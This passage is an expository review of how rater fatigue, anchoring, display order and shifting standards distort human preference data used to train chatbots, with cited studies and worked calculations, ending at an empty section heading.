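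Some interactive systems avoid tiring their users. In *Evolving machine learning workflows through interactive AutoML* (Barbudo, Ramírez and Romero, 2024), 20 people helped an evolutionary program assemble machine-learning software. None found the task tedious, and the time they spent on each interaction stayed fairly constant after the first few. The researchers concluded that fatigue did not seem to be a pressing factor.

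However, these participants did far less judging than the usual IEC user. The computer scored every candidate itself and ran for 15 generations before the first interaction. Over the remaining 35 generations, participants could step in at most ten times, to remove components they did not want the program to use. They spent about 20 minutes on this in total. Even so, 30% of them said they had paid more attention to the early interactions than to the later ones. Steady timing is also weak evidence of steady judgment, since a bored person can click at a constant pace. The study supports asking people fewer questions, but it doesn't show that they can answer hundreds without tiring.

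A rater picking between two chatbot answers has a simpler choice than someone scoring 20 images, but usually has more to read. The average rater behind the HH dataset made several times as many judgments as a full IEC search requires. That work could be light if spread over months or exhausting if done in a week, so we can't judge fatigue from the total alone.

### Accuracy within a session

Preference data rarely come with right answers, so decline within a session is easiest to see in tasks that have them. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowd workers each classified 200 images from a set of 10,000 small photographs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compares workers' accuracy on the first 100 images of each session with their accuracy on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers. At the overall average accuracy of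 94.9%, chance would produce a fall that large in only one or two of the 2,571 workers, so most of these declines are probably real.

But 18 workers are only 0.7% of the total, and a few of them scored close to chance for most of the session, so those few probably never tried. This is fairly good news for short sessions of easy work, but it is less informative about comparing two long answers on bereavement, which takes more effort and leaves more room for shortcuts.

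The individual curves are more useful than the average because they show three patterns that a developer expecting a steady decline would miss. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy between images 100 and 120 and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed close to perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

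Attention checks missed half of the declines. Each 200-image session included ten checks, and nine of the 18 workers who declined still passed at least 75% of them, the dataset's official threshold. The worker with the brief collapse passed nine out of ten, as expected, because the collapse lasted about 20 images and there was only about one check in every 20.

### Agreement over several weeks

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied a longer project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, each labelled the same 3,500 or so tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, in seven batches of 500 between March and May. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for three raters, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The decline is not visible in the overall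 kappa of 0.76, which still counts as excellent by the usual convention.

The researchers also looked for inattentive labelling by measuring how many times in a row a student gave the same label. The average run rose from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because about 42% of the finished labels are negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive, and labels in those proportions would form runs of about 1.6 in a random order. A modest change in the mix of tweets, or in how readily a student chose "neutral", could lengthen the runs even if the students were just as careful. An auditor should compare the runs in each batch with those in a shuffled copy of its labels.

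Labelling speed was a poor guide to agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. The sharpest drop in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64 between the fourth and fifth batches, came after the pace had levelled off. The students had also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) advises flagging unusually fast labels for review. This can still catch someone who isn't reading at all, but it would not have found the decline in this project.

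The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within one minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Later batches were more spread out, and the researchers suggest that coursework and tests got in the way. Another possible explanation for the high early agreement is that the students sometimes worked side by side and talked. They didn't have access to each other's answers, but near-perfect agreement is surprising when the line between negative and neutral was often ambiguous. If they did talk, the early batches were less reliable than their kappa suggests, and some of the later decline was a return to independent judgment.

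### Do tired raters become noisier or biased?

Agreement alone is a poor way to tell extra noise from a shared shortcut. Tired people agree less if they click at random, but they may agree more if they all start picking the longer answer. The Setswana students' falling agreement is therefore evidence against a strong shared shortcut in that project, whatever caused the fall.

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists that hints at a shift in their judgments toward calling scans suspicious. Specificity, the share of healthy mammograms that a reader correctly clears, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The readers were raising more false alarms, either because they had become less accurate in general or because they were quicker to call a scan suspicious. The share of cancers they found would help to distinguish the two explanations. If that share also fell,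 they had probably become noisier, and if it rose, they had lowered their threshold.

People's judgments can also shift in different directions. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, the researcher who reported growing more sensitive to "rather than" found 11.5% of uses in 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in the later set. The other researcher's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. Opposite shifts like these would largely cancel in an average. The two sets contained different examples, so some of the change may come from the examples.

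A similar comparison works for preference data. Suppose fresh raters pick the more accurate answer 70% of the time and the longer answer 55% of the time. If fatigue randomly reverses 20% of choices, both figures move towards 50%, to 62% and 53%. If tired raters instead pick the longer answer 65% of the time and the more accurate answer less often than before, they are using length as a shortcut. Developers who present pairs in random order can make this comparison between the first and last third of every session. With about 800 choices in each third, a five-point change equals two standard errors. That is too many choices for most individual raters but easy for a panel.

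In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Raters could develop this strain from content moderation or from preference work itself, when requests deal with abuse or self-harm. Because many raters share employers, schedules and material, their preferences could shift together.

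Training could amplify such a shift. If 20% of choices come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the supportive answer, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that learns this preference would score the supportive answer 0.12 higher on the Luce scale. With an RLHF penalty of 0.1, as in the flattery example, a model that began with an even split would then give the supportive answer 77% of the time.

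All the numbers in that calculation are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis with an audit plan and do not claim to have found the bias in any model. The evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderators, with little from people who rank chatbot answers. Companies may also train models to sound warm on purpose, which would produce similar answers even if the raters were not tired.

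The hypothesis's most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing material the rater has read. Only companies that keep records for each rater can test this. If raters' choices stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines, that would weaken the hypothesis. For now, the hypothesis justifies keeping these records but not correcting the data.

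### Planning the work

None of these studies gives a safe session length for comparing chatbot answers, so a developer has to measure it. One way is to run a pilot with long sessions, repeating some pairs early in two different sessions and others late in both. If the error rate is 10% early on and 20% late, self-agreement will be about 82% for the early pairs and 68% for the late ones. With around 75 repeated pairs of each type, that difference would be about two standard errors. The developer can then end sessions before the decline begins, and check how each rater's self-agreement changes over a session where there are enough data.

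Breaks probably help raters recover, but perhaps not fully. In another radiology study that Mou and colleagues cite, the performance of trainee doctors declined over each working day, partly recovered after the midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week. A ten-minute pause may therefore do less for a rater than a limit on weekly hours. A fixed fee per choice also rewards rushing, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests pay structures that do not penalise careful deliberation. It also recommends filtering out greetings and routine factual exchanges, on which many people have no real preference, and this saves raters' attention for more meaningful choices.

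Rotating raters between tasks could relieve monotony, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis gives a reason to be careful about the order. A rater who moves straight from reviewing violent material to comparing answers about grief may still feel the strain. It is also safer to have some people judge each pair early in their sessions and others late, so that fatigue affects all the pairs evenly. The Setswana results suggest that agreement would rise if everyone judged the same pair at the same moment, but raters who are all at the end of a shift may agree because they are tired.

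Attention checks are useful mainly for finding people who aren't reading. Qiu and colleagues showed raters pairs of identical answers, and the raters gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Passing such an easy check is weak evidence that someone compares close pairs carefully. Hidden repeats are a harder test. A developer can concentrate both kinds of check in the second half of a session, where problems are more likely. The amount of data such filters remove varies but can be substantial. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed checks or other abnormal behaviour.

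If answers are placed on the left or right at random, long runs of picks on the same side can serve as another check for fatigue. A run of ten or more occurs by chance in nearly 40% of sessions of 500 choices, so it isn't proof of fatigue. A run of 15 or more occurs by chance in fewer than 2%.

Mou and colleagues built a system that sends an image to a person when that person's current condition makes them likely to be reliable, and otherwise lets a classifier label it. In simulations based on the three CIFAR-10H workers described above, it was between 0.9 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored changes over time. But it learns from cases with known answers, which preferences don't have. A developer would have to use a rater's consistency on hidden repeats instead, which takes longer to measure and does not reveal when the rater takes shortcuts.

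Most of these checks depend on records that are cheap to keep at the time and impossible to reconstruct later:

| What to log for each choice | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Rater, under a lasting anonymous identifier | Self-agreement and individual curves |
| Time the pair appeared and time of the choice | Session length, breaks and pace |
| Side on which each answer appeared | Detecting a left or right habit |
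| Length and format of both answers | Comparing shortcuts early and late in a session |
| Share of distressing requests the rater saw recently | Testing the rater-state hypothesis |
| Versions of the model and the guidelines | Separating changes in raters from changes in the task |

Such records could also be used to monitor individual workers, a risk that Mou and colleagues raise about data on people's accuracy. A developer can reduce this risk by not using the logs in decisions about pay or dismissal.

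### Why pooling helps the model more than the rater

Human fatigue puts no fixed limit on the number of training rounds because a training loop, unlike an IEC search, can use other people when one rater tires. A loop of 20 rounds with 20,000 choices in each would require 400,000 choices from one person, but only 100 each from 4,000 people. The developer could also recruit fresh raters for every round.

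Pooling many people's choices also removes most individual noise, so a large group can give very stable results even if its members often contradict themselves. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split human choices at random into two halves and estimated the overall preferences from each. The reliability of the two estimates was 0.975 when the advertising was labeled and 0.966 when it was not, where 1 would be perfect.

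But two random halves contain the same proportion of tired people, so if every rater takes the same shortcut in the last hour of a shift, it appears in both halves and reliability stays high. Dividing the choices into early and late parts of each session would be a better test, because a shortcut that raters take more often as they tire would make the two estimates differ.

Raters who work under the same conditions also add less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. The average of these raters' judgments is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the real loss could be much smaller.

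Each panel member has the same limits on attention as a single IEC user. If a panel of 1,000 people works eight-hour shifts, about an eighth of the choices in every round come from people in their eighth hour of work, and doubling the panel doesn't change that fraction. Shorter shifts reduce it, and a larger panel can work shorter shifts while still making the same total number of choices.

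## Presenting candidates without anchoring the choice

The way candidates appear on the screen can influence even a well-rested rater. A displayed score, or a label on the previous round's winner, gives the rater a starting point for the judgment. The order can favour whichever candidate comes first or last, and a middling answer looks better next to a poor one. Developers control all of these things, and most are easy to change.

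### Starting points

Some interactive search methods begin by showing the user a fixed first solution. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), Buchanan and Corner tested whether this affects the solution users finally choose. They compared two methods on a problem with three competing objectives. The Zionts–Wallenius method usually gives the user a set starting solution, while free search lets the user explore the possible solutions from anywhere. The starting point influenced users of the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in free search. Buchanan and Corner proposed that a method's structure affects how strongly it anchors people. That is plausible, but the starting point may also have had an effect in free search that was too small for the experiment to detect.

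Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, ran a larger experiment with 320 people. Participants imagined renting a flat for between €700 and €1,500 a month. They named a rent in between so that dropping from €1,500 to that rent would be worth as much to them as dropping from that rent to €700. Before answering, one group considered two low rents (€860 and €1,020), another considered two high ones (€1,340 and €1,180), and a third considered none. Two more groups each considered one low and one high rent, which is called counter-anchoring. Everyone then did the same for commuting distance. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 (the bottom of the range) to 1 (the top).

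| Starting points shown | Rent | Commuting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The gap between the low and high groups is statistically significant for both questions. For rent, the gap is about €56 on the full range, although the first rents these groups saw were €480 apart.

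Counter-anchoring helped with rent, where both mixed groups' averages fell between those of the high and low groups. For commuting distance, their averages were at or slightly below the low group's, so the high starting point seems to have had little effect once people had also seen a low one. Showing no starting point worked about as well and took fewer questions. The three remedies did not differ significantly, but with only about 60 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

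The shift also affected the estimated value of whole flats. Participants had earlier adjusted three flats until they liked them equally, so all three should have scored 0.5. The third flat scored 0.52 on average in the low group and 0.59 in the high group. It scored 0.54 in the group with no starting point, so some error remained even without an anchor.

### Displayed ratings

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on the ratings that recommender systems display. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the displayed rating still pulled their own ratings towards it. The effect was linear, so doubling the distortion in the displayed rating roughly doubled the shift. It also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was. A reward model's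 score beside a chatbot answer could therefore influence raters most when they trust the model.

Recommenders learn from these ratings, so the system's errors can return to it as training data. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024) simulated the long-run result in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*. The system's predictions became less accurate, and users consumed less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionately more damage than small ones, and the effects were stronger for less popular items.

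A simple calculation suggests why the damage from anchoring might grow faster than the anchoring itself. Suppose a recommender's own limitations make it underrate a niche film by one star each time it is retrained, and viewers move 30% of the way from their own opinion to the displayed rating. The first viewers' ratings are then 0.3 stars too low. The system learns from those ratings, adds its usual one-star error and displays a rating 1.3 stars too low. With repeated retraining, the error settles at 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 stars. If viewers move 60% of the way instead, it settles at 2.5 stars. Doubling the pull more than triples the error that anchoring adds, from about 0.4 stars to 1.5.

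In this calculation, a one-off mistake would soon fade, from 0.3 stars to 0.09 and so on. But in a 2022 version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues found that deliberately distorting the recommendations for a few items, even briefly, had lasting effects on what users consumed. One likely reason, which the calculation leaves out, is that people may never watch a film with a low displayed rating and so never correct the rating.

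Zhou and colleagues also found that the bias probably can't be removed using past ratings alone. A stored three-star rating looks the same whether the viewer thought the film deserved three or would have given it four without the display. Their two proposed corrections use other information that platforms can collect. A developer who shows scores to raters should at least record which score each rater saw.

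If raters need to see an AI model's opinion, showing it late is safer. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read both an AI summary of product reviews and reviews by users. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the users' reviews than after. A rater could similarly make a first choice without help, then see the model's critique and revise if they wish, with both choices logged.

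### Consistent judgments from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that people can give orderly judgments that rest on an irrelevant number. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

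Another of their experiments is more relevant to training loops because it followed people over repeated trials. The researchers played participants an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. Over nine trials, participants then named the payment they would want to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, in similar proportions. The difference between the groups did not shrink over the trials, although everyone knew what the noise was like.

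An auditor who saw only the 50-cent group would find stable, sensible answers, and hidden repeats would not reveal the problem. Consistency across rounds therefore doesn't prove that raters' choices are valid. Sun and colleagues make the same point about their rent experiment, where a participant's answers could be consistent and still depend on the first rent shown. To test for this dependence, researchers can randomly assign similar people different starting points and compare the results.

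In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, people considered hypothetical payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises, in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen all three amounts, but those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, compared with 45 for those who had started at 10. Correcting an example in the rater guidelines may therefore not undo the original's effect on raters who have already seen it.

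In the other experiment, groups of six to eight people bid openly against each other. Bids drew closer together within seven of the eight groups, but the bids of the low-anchor groups stayed apart from those of the high-anchor groups. Raters who train together might likewise agree on a standard that another group would not share.

However, all of these effects are on prices, and raters usually choose between candidates. Ariely and colleagues found that rankings were much harder to shift. In an experiment with 90 students, social security numbers changed the payment people wanted to hear a noise but not where they ranked it among 11 annoyances, such as missing a bus. This is a good reason to ask raters for choices instead of scores. It is less reassuring when the candidates have different strengths, because the rater must then decide, for example, how much detail to give up for more warmth.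 The starting point did matter in the rent experiment, which involved this kind of trade-off.

The size of anchoring effects is also uncertain. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and noted that later studies had found weaker and less consistent effects than early ones. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that the effects generally hold across procedures, populations and settings. A developer can reasonably expect some anchoring but should measure how much.

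For example, a developer could give new raters guidelines that differ only in the sample of a good answer, which is short for half of them and long for the other half. Suppose the raters who saw the short sample pick the longer answer in 50% of 1,000 choices, and those who saw the long sample do so in 57% of another 1,000. The gap is about three standard errors if the choices are independent, and somewhat less if each rater makes many of them. The developer could then include both samples in the guidelines or neither.

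### The previous winner as a reference

Users of interactive evolutionary computation lose their sense of what counts as good after seeing many similar candidates, which gives researchers a good reason to show them the best candidate so far. Todoroki and Takagi (2000), in *User Interface of an Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Speech Processing*, had 15 people search for a filter that would make distorted speech clearer, with 20 candidates in each of five generations. Each person used two versions of the program, only one of which identified the previous generation's best candidate.

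Of the 12 people with a preference, 11 found the version with the reference easier and less tiring to use. Nine of 11 thought it also led to better results. The paper's conclusion calls this a significant improvement, but the split is not statistically significant. The users judged the quality of the final speech themselves, so if the reference had anchored them to a particular sound, they might have rated a similar final result highly for that reason alone.

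Todoroki and Takagi did not test for anchoring, but some users said they felt relieved because the reference let them confirm what they had thought was good. Using a reference this way could let an early choice influence later ones. If an early candidate won partly by luck and raters favour candidates that resemble it, the search may stay near it.

A training loop faces the same conflict, since a reference saves effort but may bias raters towards the old model's style. One compromise is to include the previous winner among the candidates, unmarked and in a random position. Raters can then compare new answers with it without knowing it was chosen before. This probably loses some of the convenience that Todoroki and Takagi's users liked.

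A developer who wants to keep marking the previous winner can measure how much the mark affects choices by hiding it from half the raters. Suppose the previous winner beats a new candidate in 58% of 1,000 choices when marked and 53% of 1,000 when unmarked. The five-point difference is a little over two standard errors, and because both groups compare the same candidates, it comes from the mark.

### Order effects in people

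In most measurements, the order in which people see two chatbot answers has a small effect on which one they choose. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) analysed some of the votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two answers, using a Bradley–Terry model that included a bonus for position. The bonus was worth 2.7 rating points, with a margin of error of 2.4, which changes the chance of winning an even contest by less than half a percentage point. Length had a much larger effect, at 41 points.

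*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. The verdicts that changed include ordinary mistakes as well as order effects, so order probably affected fewer than one comparison in ten.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a larger imbalance in data from paid annotators. The annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Excluding ties, they preferred the second answer 53% of the time. Most of the gap came from tasks where one answer was only slightly better, which is where one would expect order to matter most.

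But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. The annotators had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and the second answers led by a similar margin. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but order could also have biased the annotators in both tasks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset, shows only a slight imbalance, which either explanation could account for.

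A fixed order makes the problem worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a set of science questions where the correct answer was always Option 1. People picked Option 1 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other questions with shuffled options. Some people may have noticed the pattern, but those who knew the answer would also have picked Option 1.

Shuffling the answers after people have chosen doesn't remove the effect of the order in which they saw them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined three public datasets and randomly relabelled the two answers in each pair as A and B. This was sensible for comparing human choices with those of AI models, but in data relabelled this way, people appear to favour A about half the time, whatever order they originally saw.

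AI judges can have much stronger order effects than people. Dekoninck and colleagues put the effect at 37.5 rating points, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which AI judges picked the first text from 11% to 92% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about people, so a developer who uses both human and AI judges should test them separately.

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that people may see faster responses as more fluent or reliable. It also mentions evidence that the opening of an answer has a disproportionate influence. Developers can hide differences in speed by showing neither answer until both are complete.

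### The rest of the set

Under the Luce rule, adding a third candidate leaves the odds between the other two unchanged. Suppose two answers about grief are equally good, one warm and the other practical. A third answer is also warm but a little clumsier, and its value is 1 lower on the Luce scale. The rule predicts that the original two get 42% of the choices each and the clumsier one gets 16%.

People may instead pick the better warm answer more often because it clearly beats the clumsy one, while the practical answer is harder to compare with either. Marketing researchers call this the attraction or decoy effect, and it can raise an option's share above what it had without the decoy. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* cites work on the effect from 1982 onwards, including a 2014 paper that challenges its robustness, so it needs to be tested for in chatbot data rather than assumed.

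Near-duplicates can cause the opposite error. Suppose raters like the warm and practical answers equally, but the set contains two almost identical warm ones. Half the raters pick the practical answer and a quarter pick each warm one. A reward model that assumes the Luce rule would give the practical answer two-to-one odds against either warm answer, a gap of 0.69 on the Luce scale, even though the two styles would tie in a direct comparison. This problem could grow in later rounds as the candidates become more alike. A developer can remove near-duplicates before showing the set, or show raters pairs instead.

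Comparing answers side by side may also draw attention to differences that an ordinary user would barely notice. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who saw only one candidate rated the first more highly, probably because a number of jobs is hard to judge alone. People who saw both preferred the second. Chatbot raters typically see several answers, while users often see one. A developer could therefore have different people rate a sample of the answers individually and check whether the same ones score higher.

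Users in Todoroki and Takagi's study found it easier and less tiring to see candidates one at a time than to see all 20 at once. The researchers cautioned, however, that fewer comparisons could make the judgments less reliable.

### A randomized layout and a test for order

A safer layout shows all the candidates at once and in the same format, without scores, model names or marks on earlier winners. The software randomizes the order separately for each rater, even when several people judge the same pair, because if every rater saw the same order, a majority vote would amplify any shared habit of picking one side. It also logs the positions and the full set of candidates.

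Suppose a developer uses this layout to compare a new model with an old one and collects 2,000 choices:

| Position of the new model's answer | Choices | Wins for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,000 | 580 |
| Right | 1,000 | 520 |

The left answer won 580 + 480 = 1,060 times, or 53%. The standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the result is 2.7 standard errors from an even split and probably reflects a real order effect.

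To separate this effect from the quality of the answers, the developer can adapt a calculation that *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) applies to an AI evaluator's scores. The log-odds of a win for the new model are ln(580/420) = 0.32 on the left and ln(520/480) = 0.08 on the right. Half their sum measures the preference for the new model's answers, and half their difference measures the advantage of being on the left:

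$$\text{content} = \frac{0.32 + 0.08}{2} = 0.20, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{0.32 - 0.08}{2} = 0.12$$

A content value of 0.20 corresponds to a 55% preference for the new model. The developer would have measured 58% if the new model's answers had always appeared on the left, and 52% if they had always appeared on the right.

Randomizing the order balances the effect across choices but does not remove it from any single choice. The remaining effect acts like noise and slows the loop. The slowdown is negligible in this example, but if the order value were 1.0, the measured preference would fall from 55% to about 54%, and the loop would lose about a fifth of its push.

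The developer then looks for a cause, perhaps a right-hand answer that loads late, fixes it and repeats the test. The left answer now wins 1,016 of 2,000 choices, or 50.8%. That is consistent with no order effect, but the margin of error is 2.2 points, so the effect could still be as large as the original three points. About 10,000 choices would reduce the margin to one point. Small tests can easily miss a large effect. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one AI judge favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is 59% but still compatible with chance.

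An overall figure of 50% can also result from raters with opposite habits. Suppose 20 raters make 100 choices each, and half of them pick the left answer 65 times while the other half pick it 35 times, so the overall split is even. To detect the habits, the developer can take the difference between each rater's number of left choices and 50, square it, divide by 25, and add up the results for all raters. Chance alone would give a sum of about 20, with a standard deviation of about 6, whereas the sum here is 180.

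If four candidates are shown in random order and order doesn't affect the choice, each position should win about a quarter of the time. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports a similar check on AI judges with five candidates, where the share of first places ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% across positions. Suppose human raters make 2,000 choices and the four positions win 560, 500, 480 and 460 times. Squaring each difference from 500, dividing by 500 and adding the results gives 11.2. Chance would produce a total above 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the developer should look for an order effect that favours the first position.

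## Checking whether raters' standards have moved

Suppose raters pick the warmer of two answers 51% of the time in the first round of training and 60% of the time in the tenth. The model has changed between those rounds, so its warm answers may have improved. To rule that out, a developer can show raters the same pairs of answers in both rounds. If the preference for warmth still rises, the rise has four possible causes.

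Raters may be using the rating scale differently while liking the same things as before. They may have learned more about what they want, or what the guidelines ask for. Months of reading the model's answers may have changed their taste. Or the raters in round ten may be different people from those in round one. The right response depends on the cause, because a developer would usually want to keep what raters have learned, but not a taste they picked up from the model they are judging.

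### Scores that slide between rounds

People who score designs in IEC mostly compare the designs on the screen with each other. As the designs improve, one that earned 5 out of 5 in an early generation may earn only 3 later, even though the user likes it as much as ever. *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics* (Wang and Takagi, 2005) proposed carrying a few designs over into the next generation and using their scores to align the two generations' scales. If three carried-over designs scored 5, 4 and 4 the first time and 3, 2 and 2 the second, the scale has shifted down by two points. The program then adds two points to every score in the new generation, so a new design scored 5 counts as a 7.

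Wang and Takagi tested this on two standard mathematical functions, with a simulated user who sorted each generation's values into five grades. A program that learned to predict the corrected scores sped up the search much more than one that learned from the raw scores. Learning only from recent scores also helped, but less after the correction. The simulated user's opinions never changed, so old scores looked out of date partly because the scale had moved. They left tests with real people for later.

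The correction fails when a user really has come to like all three carried-over designs less. Their scores fall together, just as they would if the user's scale had shifted, so the program wrongly cancels the change. The ranking of the designs can help distinguish the two cases, because a shift in scale doesn't alter it, whereas a change of taste will often put a different design on top.

Choices between candidates are largely unaffected by changes in raters' standards, because the Luce rule depends only on differences in value. But in many preference datasets, raters also score how much better the winner is, or how helpful each answer is from 1 to 5, and these scores can shift with their standards. A developer who wants to compare rounds should rely on the choices, and use the scores only if some of the same answers appear in both rounds.

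### Learning what one wants

People often start judging before they know what they like. In *Analysis of Changes Occurring to Interactive Evolutionary Computation Users*, Take, Onishi and colleagues (2021) had people repeat the same interactive evolutionary computation task several times, starting afresh each time. Most became more aware of their preferences. The researchers also found a trace of this change in the designs' "genes" by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one gene's setting helps predict another's. For example, someone who discovers that they like bright shapes only on dark backgrounds will keep choosing designs that combine the two.

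Early choices may therefore be a poor guide to what a person will want after some practice. This is a reason to be careful with language-model training methods that keep every old choice in the dataset, and not to treat a new rater's first answers as the true standard when experienced raters choose differently.

Quiroz, Louis and colleagues argue in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* that users also revise their goal as they see what is possible, so the best design keeps changing. In their example, someone looking for a navy blue dress comes to prefer ultramarine but still wants something blue. Their experiments don't test whether people do this, because they use simulated users whose fixed goal is to get as many ones as possible in a string of 100 digits. To represent wavering, they have the simulated user sometimes pick the second-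 or third-best candidate.

It is reasonable to treat a change of mind as noise when a user choosing a dress wavers between two shades of blue, but not when the user has given up on blue and now wants red, because the new choices consistently contradict the old ones. A program that averages the old and new choices may settle on purple, which the user never wanted.

An IEC user is free to change goals, but when paid raters change their standard, a developer has to ask whether the new standard serves the model's users better. A rater who starts to prefer cautious medical answers after learning that confident ones are often wrong has probably improved.

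### Recommendations that change taste

Recommender researchers have built the most detailed models of how exposure could change what people like. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's liking for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After the person consumes item q, their taste p moves according to

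$$p_{t+1} \;\propto\; p_t + \alpha\,(p_t\cdot q)\,q$$

where the symbol ∝ means that the new arrow is rescaled to length 1, and α sets the speed. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and they move further when they feel more strongly.

Suppose α is 0.1 and someone is nearly indifferent to a kind of music, with a liking of 0.1. If the system keeps recommending that music, their liking rises to 0.25 after 10 plays, 0.56 after 20 and 0.98 after 40. Someone who starts at −0.1 moves just as far the other way, so two people who began with similar tastes end up with strong, opposite feelings about the same music.

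Dean and Morgenstern point out that this makes high ratings almost trivial to achieve, because the system only has to find something the user mildly likes and repeat it. Good ratings therefore don't prove that the system found what the user originally wanted. Dean and Morgenstern also show how a system could vary its recommendations to keep tastes roughly where they started, if the catalogue is rich enough.

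In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), the system learns users' tastes as if they were fixed, while those tastes shift towards what it recommends. Under some conditions, it still learned what the population liked, but algorithms that mostly repeated what had worked before could polarize users. The nearest equivalent in language-model training is a loop in which the candidates have become very similar.

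Random fluctuations in a user's interests don't break this kind of loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, assumed that interest in an item rises slightly whenever the user accepts it and falls slightly whenever they reject it. Adding noise slowed the growth of interest but didn't stop it, while occasional resets limited it. If interest rises by an average of 0.005 a step and has a 1% chance per step of resetting to a new starting value, its expected growth since the last reset stays below about 0.5. That is a noticeable change, since initial interests in their model range from −1 to 1.

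Replacing some raters each round might act as a reset of this kind, because the model's outputs have had less chance to shape newcomers' tastes. The reset would be incomplete if the newcomers already use the same model at home.

Repeated exposure can also lower liking, through boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people who get highly personalized recommendations soon tire of items that are too alike. The feedback loop then tends to correct itself. Raters could tire of a model's favourite phrases in the same way, as readers do with "rather than". An auditor should therefore test whether raters who have read thousands of the model's answers favour its style either more or less than newcomers do.

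### Does choosing something make people like it more?

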